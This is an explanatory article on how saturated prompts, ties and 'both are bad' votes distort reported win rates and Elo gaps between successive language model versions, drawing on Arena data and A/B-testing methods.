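# How Saturated Prompts and Ties Distort Win Rates Between Model Versions

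## What does a head-to-head win rate measure?

A head-to-head win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one language model's answer to another's. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers often replace them with a new model or a dated snapshot of the same line, and someone has to decide whether each replacement is better. A common way is to give both versions the same prompts (the questions and instructions that users type), show both answers to a judge, and count the votes. The judge may be a person or another language model.

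In a head-to-head comparison, a judge reads two answers side by side and records a verdict. The answers carry neutral labels such as "Model A" and "Model B" so that the judge can't vote on reputation. On Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), the best-known public site for such votes, visitors write their own prompts and see the models' names only after voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists the site's four voting buttons as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that visitors who can't choose after the first pair of answers can continue the conversation until a winner emerges, and that the last two buttons are for people who remain unsure.

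A *decisive vote* is a vote for one of the two answers. A *tie* is a verdict that neither answer is better. A verdict of "both are bad" also leaves no winner, but it means that neither answer was good enough, so it should be counted separately from ties wherever the data allow. Some tests offer neither option and use *forced choice*, where the judge must pick an answer and has to guess if they see no difference.

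In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They found that 44% of votes between two versions of one model had no winner, compared with 35% of votes between unrelated models. Equally good answers are only one of several possible reasons for a vote without a winner.

### Why developers compare releases in pairs

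Chiang and colleagues asked people which of two answers was better, rather than having them grade each release separately, say from 1 to 10, because they could not hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard. Comparing answers requires no agreed standard. It also requires no answer key, which matters for the many requests (a condolence letter, advice about a job offer) that have no single correct answer.

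Another reason to compare versions side by side is that people's standards change. Chen and colleagues analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. In fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, so voters had become harder to please. Over 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. A developer who collected grades for an old release in 2023 and for a new one in 2024 would have held the new one to a stricter standard. A side-by-side test mostly avoids this problem because the same judge sees both versions at the same time.

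As Bakshi and colleagues remark, how the new version compares with the old one is also exactly what a lab cares about when it ships a model.

One limitation of a win rate is that every vote counts equally, however much better the preferred answer is. An answer that corrects a dangerous drug dose earns one vote, the same as an answer with slightly tidier headings. A win rate therefore measures how often judges prefer one version on a particular set of prompts, and only indirectly by how much. It also doesn't measure absolute quality, because a comparison of two poor models can produce an 80% win rate just as a comparison of two excellent ones can.

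### Where the comparisons take place

Public arenas get their prompts from whoever visits. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings, and developers may enter unreleased models under codenames, so a model can collect votes before its maker decides whether to release it. The platform chooses which models to pair, and some pairs of versions meet much more often than others. In the early results that Chiang and colleagues published, GPT-4 Turbo had a 68% win rate against the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, from 2,564 battles. In the log that Bakshi and colleagues studied, battles between yi-large and its preview version produced only 229 decisive votes, and the two models' ratings depend mainly on votes against other models.

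Researchers who cannot wait for a crowd to vote use a fixed set of prompts and a language model as judge. A well-known example is Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* data, which cover 500 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 compares a model's answer with one from a fixed baseline, the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, and gives a verdict on a five-level scale. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 0.714 and the June 2024 version 0.666. These scores come from comparisons with the baseline, so the reader has to infer how the two versions would fare against each other. AlpacaEval 2.0, another fixed set with a baseline, is still used as a headline measure. For example, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used win rates on it to judge a new training method in *SP2DPO*. Arena has a different kind of automatic judge, a model it trained on millions of human votes to give each answer a numerical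 score. Two scores will almost never be exactly equal, so there are ties only if somebody decides how small a gap counts as one.

Developers also run their own side-by-side tests, which supply many of the percentages in release announcements. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports a 64.78% preference for the new model over the one it replaced, based on two weeks of blind pairwise tests on live traffic. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) gives win rates over the earlier GPT-4o of 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% for three groups of queries. It defines win rate as the percentage of queries on which testers preferred GPT-4.5, which, read literally, would count a tie against GPT-4.5. Anthropic reported that users of its coding tool preferred Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) to Sonnet 4.5 roughly 70% of the time, and to Opus 4.5, its strongest model in November 2025, 59% of the time. None of the three announcements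 gives the number of votes or an explicit rule for ties.

### From votes to ratings

An arena with a hundred models has thousands of possible pairs, and a table of thousands of win rates is no use to anybody. The standard way to compress it is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor one score and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two scores. If model *i* has score s_i and model *j* has score s_j, then

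P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)).

The same statement in terms of odds is simpler to work with. The odds of a win are P / (1 − P), so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1, and the formula becomes

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = s_i − s_j.

Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the chances, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The analyst chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. With two models and only decisive votes, the gap between the scores is the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, which is the observed win rate in another form.

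With more than two models, the differences between scores add, so the odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, the formula predicts that A beats C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared directly. This is how an arena can rate two versions with few or no direct votes between them.

Leaderboards usually print the scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

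gap in Elo points = 400 × log10( P / (1 − P) ).

A 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1, as *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, also notes. One unit of Bradley-Terry score is about 174 points. Chatbot Arena first used the Elo rating system, but Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry because it gives better statistical estimates. People in the field still tend to call the resulting numbers Elo.

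If ties played no part in xAI's 64.78% win rate, the odds of a win were 0.6478 / 0.3522, or 1.84 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 1.84 is 0.265, and multiplying that by 400 gives a gap of 106 points. The formula P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)) converts a gap back to a win rate, which is useful when reading leaderboards. In the same announcement, xAI described a 31-point lead on Arena over the best model from a rival company as "commanding". A 31-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 54%.

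### One result, two win rates

The Bradley-Terry formula covers only wins and losses, so anyone who fits it to real votes must first decide how to handle ties. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) counts each tie as half a win for each side. Chatbot Arena's rule is equivalent. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), it counts a tie as one win and one loss, and a decisive vote as two wins for the preferred model. This kind of scoring treats a draw as evidence. In the arena procedure, as Tang, Zhang and colleagues describe it in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), a draw leads to an adjustment of both models' ratings. By contrast, the standard model in *What Wins a Vote?* uses only decisive battles.

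The *half-tie win rate* is wins plus half the ties, divided by all comparisons. The *decisive win rate* leaves out ties and divides wins by wins plus losses. Ties can be handled in other ways, but these two are enough to show the difficulty.

The gap between the two percentages depends on the prompts. If a user asks two recent models for the capital of France, both will name Paris in a pleasant sentence. This is a *saturated prompt*, one that both models handle so well that comparing their answers gives little evidence of which model is better. On a *contested prompt*, the answers differ enough in quality for a careful judge to prefer one, as when one version finds an obscure fault in a long program and the other misses it. The older version can win a contested prompt, because new releases get some things wrong that their predecessors got right.

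Suppose a developer tests a new version against the old one on 1,000 prompts, with one vote on each. 700 of the prompts are saturated, and all of them end in ties. The other 300 are contested, and the judges pick a winner every time.

| Prompts | New version wins | Old version wins | Ties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | 0 | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Contested | 240 | 60 | 0 | 300 |
| All | 240 | 60 | 700 | 1,000 |

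This example uses simplified numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow. In real votes, some judges will pick a favourite between two equally good answers, and some will call a tie where a careful reader would not. The example's share of ties is also well above the 44% that Bakshi and colleagues found for version pairs on Arena.

The half-tie win rate gives the new version its 240 wins and half of the 700 ties:

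(240 + 350) / 1,000 = 59%.

The decisive win rate ignores the ties:

240 / (240 + 60) = 80%.

The difference looks even larger on the Elo scale, where a win rate of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) corresponds to a gap of 241 points and a win rate of 59% (odds of 1.44 to 1) to a gap of 63 points. Both rates are correctly calculated from the same thousand votes.

The half-tie rate is the chance that the new version wins on a prompt drawn at random from this set, if a coin toss settles ties. The decisive rate is the chance that the judge prefers the new version, given that the judge has a preference. Neither rate shows how many prompts were tied. A release that won 590 prompts and lost 410, with no ties, would have the same 59% half-tie rate as the release in the table, but it would be worse than its predecessor on 410 prompts instead of 60. A release that won 8 prompts, lost 2 and tied on 990 would have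 the same 80% decisive rate, though hardly anyone would notice the change.

So a 59% win rate, such as Anthropic's figure for Sonnet 4.6 against Opus 4.5, could come from very different sets of votes if we don't know how ties were counted. We do know this for the thousand-prompt example, where a user whose requests all resemble the 700 saturated prompts would see no improvement, and one whose requests all resemble the 300 contested prompts would get a better answer from the new version four times in five. If the developer can publish only one number, which of these two results describes the new version?

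## How far do saturated prompts pull a win rate towards 50%?

The 80% describes the new version on contested prompts, the 59% describes it on the whole set, and a short formula connects them. Let *s* be the share of prompts that are saturated and *p* the new version's win rate on the contested ones. Neither version has an advantage on a saturated prompt, so the new version scores 50% there. Its win rate on the whole set, *W*, is the average of 50% and *p*, weighted by how common each kind of prompt is:

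W = s × 1/2 + (1 − s) × p,

which rearranges to

W = 1/2 + (1 − s)(p − 1/2).

The last bracket is the new version's lead over an even split, and saturated prompts multiply that lead by 1 − s. In the thousand-prompt example, s is 0.7 and p is 0.8, so the lead shrinks from 30 percentage points to 9, and W is 59%.

Saturated prompts pull the win rate towards 50% even without ties. Under forced choice, guesses on the 700 saturated prompts will give each version about 350 votes, and the new version will again finish with about 590 wins. The analyst now has no ties to drop, so the decisive win rate is also 59%, and nobody can work out the 80% from the vote totals.

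The shrinkage is a little greater on the Elo scale. The Elo gap falls from 241 points to 63, or 26% of its original size, while the lead in percentage points falls to 30% of its original size. Near an even split, one percentage point of win rate adds about 7 Elo points. At higher win rates it adds much more (going from 80% to 90% adds about 140 points), so dilution shrinks large Elo gaps proportionally more than small ones.

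### The highest win rate a release can reach

Suppose the new version improves so much that it wins every contested prompt. Then p is 1 and the formula becomes

W = 1 − s/2.

If 70% of prompts are saturated, the new version's win rate can't exceed 65%, a lead of about 108 Elo points, because the old version gets half the credit on every saturated prompt.

| Saturated share | Win rate if p = 80% | Elo gap if p = 80% | Ceiling | Elo gap at the ceiling |
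|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 241 | 100% | no limit |
| 30% | 71% | 156 | 85% | 301 |
| 50% | 65% | 108 | 75% | 191 |
| 70% | 59% | 63 | 65% | 108 |
| 90% | 53% | 21 | 55% | 35 |

A win rate of 65% appears twice in the table, once for a release that loses one in five contested prompts when half of all prompts are saturated, and once for a release that loses no contested prompts when 70% are saturated.

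The same ceiling also limits the share of prompts that could have been saturated. If saturated prompts split evenly, that share is at most 2(1 − W) for a win rate of W. Anthropic's two figures for Sonnet 4.6 give only wide limits, assuming that ties counted as half. The saturated share could be up to 60% for the 70% win rate over Sonnet 4.5, and up to 82% for the 59% win rate over Opus 4.5.

Arena's votes give a more direct limit. Bakshi and colleagues counted 44% of votes between versions of one model as having no winner. If each of those is worth half a win, the newer versions can't score above 78% across the whole collection, even if they win every other vote.

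### Steady progress that looks like a slowdown

Suppose a developer compares each release with the one before it, using everyday prompts. In the comparison between versions 1 and 2, 30% of the prompts are saturated. Between versions 2 and 3, 70% are saturated, because both models handle most everyday requests well. The newer version wins 80% of the contested prompts in both comparisons, but its reported win rate drops from 71% to 59%, and the Elo gap from 156 points to 63. Even if version 3 had won every contested prompt, its win rate would have been only 65%.

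This slowdown is partly real. A user with everyday requests gains less from the third version than from the second, because fewer of those requests left room for a better answer. But on the requests that did, each release beat the last by the same margin, so the slowdown doesn't show that the developer is running out of ways to improve the model. Readers can't tell from a series of win rates whether a slowdown comes from saturation or from smaller improvements unless the developer also reports s or p for each release.

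The saturated share can also fall. Chen and colleagues found that Arena's voters grew harder to please, and people may bring harder tasks to better models. Either change would turn some saturated prompts back into contested ones and make progress look faster than it was.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) contains an example of dilution in real votes. Scale AI, a data company, runs a chat application that occasionally shows users two answers side by side. The company compared Claude models with and without extended thinking, which is extra reasoning before the answer. Thinking raised the win rate on difficult prompts but made little difference on easier ones, and the difficult prompts were too rare to affect the overall result. Most prompts rated 3 or lower on a five-point difficulty scale, a level that Scale AI describes as solvable with a high-school or undergraduate education.

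Before correction for style, Claude Opus 4.1 and its thinking variant tied for second place, and Opus 4 and its thinking variant tied for sixth. Sonnet 4's thinking variant ranked two places below the ordinary one. A reader who saw only the leaderboard would have concluded that the extra reasoning did not help.

### When easy prompts favour the worse version

So far the votes on saturated prompts have split evenly. Even splits can shrink a lead almost to nothing, but they can't turn it into a deficit. If judges who see no difference in substance vote for the longer or better-formatted answer, the split is no longer even. Let *q* be the new version's win rate on saturated prompts. The formula becomes

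W = s × q + (1 − s) × p.

Suppose the new version wins 60% of the saturated prompts because it uses more headings and bold text than the old one, but wins only 40% of the contested prompts because it is worse at difficult work. With 700 saturated prompts and 300 contested ones, it wins 420 + 120 = 540 in total. The developer reports a 54% win rate, equivalent to a lead of 28 Elo points, even though the new version is 70 points behind on the contested prompts. Dropping ties doesn't correct this, because votes for the neater answer aren't ties.

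If a new version loses on contested prompts but wins on saturated ones, its total win rate is above 50% whenever s is greater than (1/2 − p) / (q − p). In this example, that threshold is one half. If the new version won only 20% of the contested prompts, more than 75% of the set would have to be saturated for the total to wrongly show it as the better version.

A 60% win rate may be plausible even on prompts where neither answer is better, because votes correlate with length and formatting. In Scale AI's data, answers 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Correcting for length and formatting narrowed the spread of ratings among ten models from 365 points to 208.

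The French votes in *What Wins a Vote?* allow a closer estimate. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after controlling for which model wrote it and for other formatting. That would raise a 50% win rate to 54%. If the answer also had one standard deviation more headers, lists and emoji, its odds would be about 1.43 to 1, a 59% win rate. So a version that uses much more formatting than its predecessor could win close to 60% of votes on saturated prompts. But the link between bold text and winning was far weaker in conversations of more than one turn.

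On the same arena's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on the correction for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. Reversals between two models were less common. In the research data, correcting the ratings for formatting changed which model was rated stronger in 5.3% of battles.

These are associations across all prompts, and some of the extra votes may be deserved. A longer answer may win because it covers more, and a list may make instructions easier to follow. If formatting were only a distraction, correcting for it should bring an arena's ranking closer to the results of capability tests. *What Wins a Vote?* compared the French rankings with seven such tests and found that agreement with all seven was slightly lower after the correction, though every difference was within the margin of error.

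Indirect evidence also suggests that superficial features matter more when quality is similar. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) used language models to judge pairs of scientific papers and checked whether changing the order of the papers changed the verdicts. Verdicts were less consistent for papers with similar review scores, although the effect was weak. A bias towards the first answer does little harm if the order is random, because each version benefits equally often, whereas heavy formatting always benefits the version that uses it.

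A reversal may have causes other than length and formatting. *Studying the Frontier*, by LMArena (now Arena), compares ratings on general prompts with ratings on the hardest prompts from expert users, as of December 2025. On general prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 was rated 1460 and xAI's Grok 4.1 was rated 1465. On expert prompts, Opus 4.5 was rated 1545 and Grok 4.1 was rated 1440, which raises the expected win rate for Opus 4.5 from 49% to 65%. Both sets of ratings already include a correction for style, so the measured style features can't fully explain the change. The voters differ as well as the prompts, and experts may want different things from an answer.

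xAI's Grok 4 had a rating 22 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while its successor, Grok 4.1, had a rating 25 points lower. Moving from general to expert prompts therefore shifted the gap between the two models by 47 points in Grok 4's favor.

### Prompts of graded difficulty

A more realistic set of prompts would range from requests that any recent model can handle to requests that most of them fail, rather than splitting neatly into saturated and contested. The new version's advantage would grow with difficulty, and in the following example its odds of winning double at each step.

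| Difficulty | Share of prompts | Odds of a win | Elo gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Easy | 20% | 2 to 1 | 120 | 66.7% |
| Moderate | 15% | 4 to 1 | 241 | 80.0% |
| Hard | 10% | 8 to 1 | 361 | 88.9% |
| Very hard | 5% | 16 to 1 | 482 | 94.1% |

The weighted average of the win rates is 64%, which corresponds to an Elo gap of 99 points. This is far below the 482-point gap on the hardest prompts, mainly because those prompts are rare. But it is also below the 120-point weighted average of the five Elo gaps.

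The missing 21 points come from the shape of the logistic curve that links Elo gaps to win rates. Doubling the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 raises the win rate by 17 percentage points. Doubling them from 8:1 to 16:1 raises it by only 5, because the win rate is already 89% and cannot exceed 100%. The new version's largest Elo advantages therefore add proportionally less to the overall win rate than its smaller ones.

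Some flattening occurs even when the new version has the same advantage on every prompt. Medical statisticians call this *non-collapsibility*, meaning that the odds ratio for a whole population can differ from the odds ratio within every group, even in a perfect randomised trial. We can adapt an example from *Making apples from oranges* to a pass/fail test by replacing its two treatments with two model versions. The prompts are spread evenly from nearly impossible to trivially easy (−10 to 10 on the log-odds scale), and on every prompt the new version's odds of passing are ten times the old version's.

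On average, the old version passes 50% of the prompts and the new one about 62%, so the overall odds ratio is only 1.6. On the Elo scale, a 400-point advantage on every prompt shrinks to 81 points overall. Both versions pass the easiest prompts and fail the hardest, so only the prompts in between can show the improvement.

Differences between percentages don't have this problem, as *Effect modification and non-collapsibility together may lead to conflicting treatment decisions* explains. An analyst with results for several groups of prompts should therefore average the win rates, weighted by each group's share, and then convert the result to Elo points, because averaging the Elo gaps gives a different answer. According to *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, the distortion grows with both the size of the effect and the influence of the other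 factor (here, difficulty), and it disappears when either is zero. Two versions with equal chances on every prompt will therefore look equal after averaging. The same curvature is one reason the rating gaps between successive releases don't add up.

### How online experiments deal with dilution

Companies that run websites had this problem long before chatbots became popular. They test a change with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new version of the site and compares the results. Many changes can affect only a few of those users. For example, a better weather forecast on a search engine can't affect people who never search for the weather, so including them dilutes the measured effect.

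Deng and Hu (2015), in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, describe how Microsoft handled this at its search engine, Bing, where some features appeared in less than 0.1% of traffic. In a *trigger analysis*, the analyst keeps only the users whom the change could have affected. For users who saw the old site, this requires a record of when the new feature would have appeared. The analyst measures the effect among the triggered users and then converts it back to the whole population:

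overall effect = effect on triggered users × triggered share of all users.

This is the dilution formula with different terms. The lead on contested prompts, p − 1/2, is the effect on triggered users, and 1 − s is the triggered share. Multiplying 30 percentage points by 0.3 again gives 9 percentage points. Deng, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Zero to Hero*, call the two steps together trigger-dilute analysis. In a recent example, the online retailer Wayfair tested AI summaries of product reviews. The summaries reached 34% of customers and had an effect of 0.20% on them, or about 0.07% across everyone in the test.

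Deng and Hu care about the conversion because a large effect is often easier to achieve in a small group. A large improvement to a rarely used feature may help users less overall than a slight improvement to a common one. Similarly, a language model with a high win rate on contested prompts may offer little overall improvement if its users seldom send such prompts.

The conversion assumes that the change had no effect on the cases left out. Deng and Hu recommend testing this by running the same comparison on the excluded data, where the two groups should look alike. Their three example experiments, which triggered for 5%, 33% and 65% of users, showed no detectable effect in the excluded data. A model developer can similarly check whether votes on supposedly saturated prompts split evenly. A 60–40 split would mean that the simple formula doesn't apply and style may be deciding the votes.

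An analyst who averages results within each user first can make a subtler mistake. Deng and Hu give the example of a feature that saves one user 100 milliseconds in one of two sessions and saves another user 20 milliseconds in one of ten. The average savings per session are 50 and 2 milliseconds, so the average across the two users is 26. The shortcut multiplies the average triggered saving (60 milliseconds) by the average triggered share (30%) and gets 18. This is too low because the user who gained more per triggered session also triggered the feature in a larger share of sessions.

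With a new model, programmers might likewise send more contested prompts than other users and gain more on each one. If the developer wants every user to count equally, the safe method is to multiply each user's average gain per contested prompt by that user's share of contested prompts, and then average the results across users.

The closest parallel to comparing model versions is an Amazon study, *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (Das, Lee and Sinha, 2024), which considers an old and a new model that rank the pictures on a product page. A visit counts as triggered if the two models would order the pictures differently. Running both models on every visit is expensive, so Das, Lee and Sinha estimate the triggered share from a sample. In their simulations, sampling 0.1% or less of visits was enough to make the resulting bias negligible. A developer could likewise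 estimate the share of contested prompts by having people examine a random sample of user prompts. Leaving out cases that can't show a difference also makes the measurement more precise, which affects how many prompts a test needs.

The parallel is limited because a computer can check whether two rankings of the same pictures are identical, but two versions of a language model will rarely write exactly the same answer, even to a trivial question. A difference in wording is therefore a poor sign that a prompt is contested. How much the answers differ is more informative. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) ranked prompts by a statistical measure of the distance between two models' answers. The top 20% of prompts had 54% fewer ties than a random selection. A developer can calculate such a measure before anybody votes, just as Amazon can compare two rankings without knowing what the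 customer bought. Dropping ties instead uses the votes to decide which prompts count, and that recovers the win rate on contested prompts only if judges record ties on the saturated prompts and nowhere else.

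## What does a tie tell us about the prompt, the models and the judge?

Judges don't record ties only on saturated prompts. A voter who sees two answers and clicks "tie" may have any of several reasons:

- The two models are about equally good, like chess players who draw a game.
- The prompt is so easy that any recent model would handle it well.
- The question has one right answer and both models gave it. It may be a hard question, but there is still nothing to choose between the answers.
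- Both answers are wrong or useless.
- The judge can't see the difference, or doesn't care enough to look for it.

An analyst who drops ties to find the win rate on contested prompts assumes that the ties occurred for the second or third reason, where both models did well. Moving two ratings closer together after a draw, as some arenas do, relies on the first reason instead.

### Equal models or easy prompts?

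In the Elo system, each vote changes a model's rating by

K × (result − expected result),

where the result is 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets the size of the step. A model rated 100 points above its opponent has an expected result of 0.64. If the two draw, it falls short by 0.14, so with K set to 10 it loses 1.4 points and its opponent gains 1.4. That is reasonable if the draw is evidence that the ratings were too far apart. It is hard to justify if the prompt was to name the capital of France.

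Tang and colleagues tested whether these adjustments make ratings more accurate. They used three sets of real votes from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 battles between 55 text models, 24,000 between 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 between 17 models that can read images. Between 30% and 40% of the battles in each set were draws. The researchers went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating the ratings. They predicted a draw whenever the two models' expected results were close enough.

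They did this with four rating systems: Elo, an online version of Bradley-Terry, Glicko-2 (a chess system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is) and TrueSkill (designed to match players on Xbox Live). Then they repeated the test without updating the ratings after draws. They still counted draws when scoring the predictions, so a rating system would have done worse if skipping those updates had lost useful information.

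All four systems did better on average. As a control, Tang and colleagues skipped the same number of updates at random, which made almost no difference.

| Rating system | Change in accuracy, random updates skipped | Change in accuracy, draw updates skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | −0.1% | +3.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | −0.1% | +1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | −0.1% | +0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 0.0% | +0.5% |

These changes are relative, and most are small. On the web-search battles, for example, Bradley-Terry's accuracy rose from 46.28% to 47.29%. Skipping the updates also improved the prediction of draws at any given level of accuracy on wins and losses, so the improvement didn't come from predicting wins better at the expense of draws. Still, the experiment tests only one use of draws, pulling two ratings together. Draws might contain information about the models that this rule uses badly.

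The second part of the study looked at which queries end in draws. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 queries from the text battles for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries (difficulty 0) and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones (subjectivity 0). The other ratings made no significant difference, except that the most subjective queries ended in draws less often. Tang and colleagues also found that, across all 106,000 battles, draws were about equally common at every gap between the two models' ratings except the largest, where they were 4% to 11% less likely.

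So an easy query predicts a draw better than a close match does, but not by much. If 35% of other queries end in draws, a ratio of 1.37 means that 48% of the easiest ones do, so about half of the easiest queries still produce a winner. Even if half of all queries had a difficulty of 0, the extra draws on them would make up less than a fifth of all draws. The true link may be stronger, since one model did all the labelling and any mistakes it made would tend to weaken the measured link.

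Saturated prompts that still produce a winner affect the decisive win rate as much as ties do. In the earlier thousand-prompt example, judges recorded a tie on all 700 saturated prompts. Suppose they instead pick a winner on half of them and those votes split evenly. The new version then has 240 + 175 = 415 wins and 60 + 175 = 235 losses, so its decisive win rate is 64% rather than 80%. The half-tie win rate is still 59%.

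Some evidence goes against the finding that close matches hardly matter. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes each. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs and 21.1% among pairs where neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes. The tie rate tended to fall as the stronger model's lead grew, with a fairly strong correlation of −0.575 across all pairs.

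Lee measured how close two models were by the votes between them, while Tang and colleagues used the gap between the models' overall ratings, which depend mostly on votes against other models. The two studies probably also counted different votes as ties. Tang and colleagues describe only one kind of draw, and their share of 30–40% is about what one gets by adding Arena's "both are bad" votes to its ordinary ties. Lee's much lower rates look like ordinary ties alone. If close models produce more ordinary ties but no more "both are bad" votes, combining the two would hide part of the link between closeness and ties.

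I don't think Lee's result justifies moving two models' ratings closer together after every tie. A high tie rate over several hundred votes is evidence that two models perform similarly, and versions of one model do tie more often than unrelated models. But a single tie is weak evidence, because it could equally have come from an easy prompt.

### Ties between good answers and ties between bad ones

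Many analyses combine "tie" and "both bad" votes, but Arena's public data keep them separate, as in the 140,000 conversations that LMArena (2025) released. In the older log that Chen and colleagues studied, 18.7% of all votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so voters judged both answers bad in nearly half of the votes without a winner. The proportion was similar at *RSI Arena*, a small arena that ran for four days in October 2026, where people cast 1,003 decisive votes, 159 ties and 129 votes for "both are bad".

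A "both are bad" vote can conceal a preference. Chen and colleagues describe such votes with a simple model in which each voter has a minimum standard, *r*, and sees the two answers as having qualities q_a and q_b. The voter rejects both answers if

max(q_a, q_b) < r,

and otherwise votes for the better one. Suppose the answers deserve 3 and 5 out of 10. A voter with a minimum of 4 picks the second answer, and a voter with a minimum of 6 rejects both, although they agree about which is better. By the definition used here, this is a contested prompt, and an analyst who treats the rejection as an ordinary tie will file it with the saturated ones.

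The votes on unchanged pairs of models suggest that this happens often. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share of ties fell by only 0.09 points a month, well within the margin of error, while the share of decisive votes fell by 1.62 points. So the additional "both are bad" votes mostly replaced votes for one of the answers.

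Harsher voters can therefore change a half-tie win rate even when neither model changes. The stronger model in these pairs won about two thirds of the decisive votes, which made up about 64% of all votes. If each remaining vote counts as half a win, the stronger model's win rate is 50% + 64% × 1/6, or 60.7%. If the share of decisive votes fell at the measured pace for a year, it would be about 45%, and the half-tie win rate would be 57.5%. The decisive win rate would still be two thirds if it held steady, as it did in 2024.

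Prompt difficulty explains only part of the "both are bad" votes. Chen and colleagues looked at single-turn English prompts with no code, mathematics, complexity or problem-solving, and found that voters still rejected both answers 14.7% of the time, compared with 17.1% for all prompts. The share varied more with the models. It was 23.2% when both models were open-weight (anyone can download their files) and 13.0% when both were dated releases from OpenAI or Anthropic.

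AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), a conference talk by Peter Gostev of Arena, gives more recent figures that seem to point the other way. Gostev looked only at battles between the top 25 models. The share of "both are bad" votes was about 17–20% before reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, and to about 9% in the latest period. On expert software prompts, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. The improvement was smaller in medicine, finance and law.

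The two trends are compatible because Chen and colleagues followed models that never changed, while Gostev followed whichever models were among the best at the time, and these kept improving. Better answers could therefore offset rising standards only in Gostev's data. In the simple model, the share of rejections rises if *r* rises while the answers stay the same, and falls if the answers improve faster than *r* rises.

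The periods also differ. The log that Chen and colleagues used ends in August 2024, just before o1 appeared, and most of the fall that Gostev describes came later. During the period the log covers, better models and higher standards roughly cancelled out. "Both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of votes across all battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though a typical model at the end would have been expected to score 78% against a typical one from the start.

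Gostev's figures aren't strictly comparable over time either, as he points out, because people's prompts and expectations have changed. According to LMArena, the shares of coding prompts and hard prompts both rose substantially in 2025. Harder prompts should have produced more rejections, so the models' improvement on a fixed set of prompts may have been larger than the fall from 17–20% to 9% suggests. The talk doesn't establish whether the rejections that disappeared became ties or decisive votes. This matters when comparing two versions, because a prompt that both used to fail could now be saturated, or one version could now beat the other on it.

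Chen and colleagues propose a better way to collect the votes. Voters would have to choose between the answers in every pair, then say separately whether the answers are acceptable. A voter who thinks both answers are poor would still record which is worse.

### The question and the person asked

How often people record ties depends heavily on what they are asked. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, they gave five separate verdicts and wrote a reason for each verdict.

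| Which answer is better on... | Share of ties |
|---|---|
| Safety | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% |
| Relevance | 42.7% |
| Naturalness | 38.4% |
| Overall quality | 13.8% |

The prompts, models and annotators are the same in every row. Most of the prompts were everyday requests or news articles to summarise, which give a model little opportunity to be harmful, and this is probably why the annotators rarely saw a difference in safety. A pair of answers can therefore be saturated on one criterion and contested on another. In 10.2% of the comparisons, annotators preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on a different criterion. Someone may call such a pair a tie overall because the two answers' advantages cancel out, rather than because neither answer has an advantage.

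Annotators' habits seem to matter too. Annotators in Hindi and Urdu worked on translations of the same 20 prompts, but the share of ties on overall quality was 2.0% in Hindi and 33.5% in Urdu. Mikhailov and colleagues had only 15 annotators for seven languages, so one or two people who were quick or slow to call a tie could account for much of the gap. The models may also have written more evenly matched answers in Urdu.

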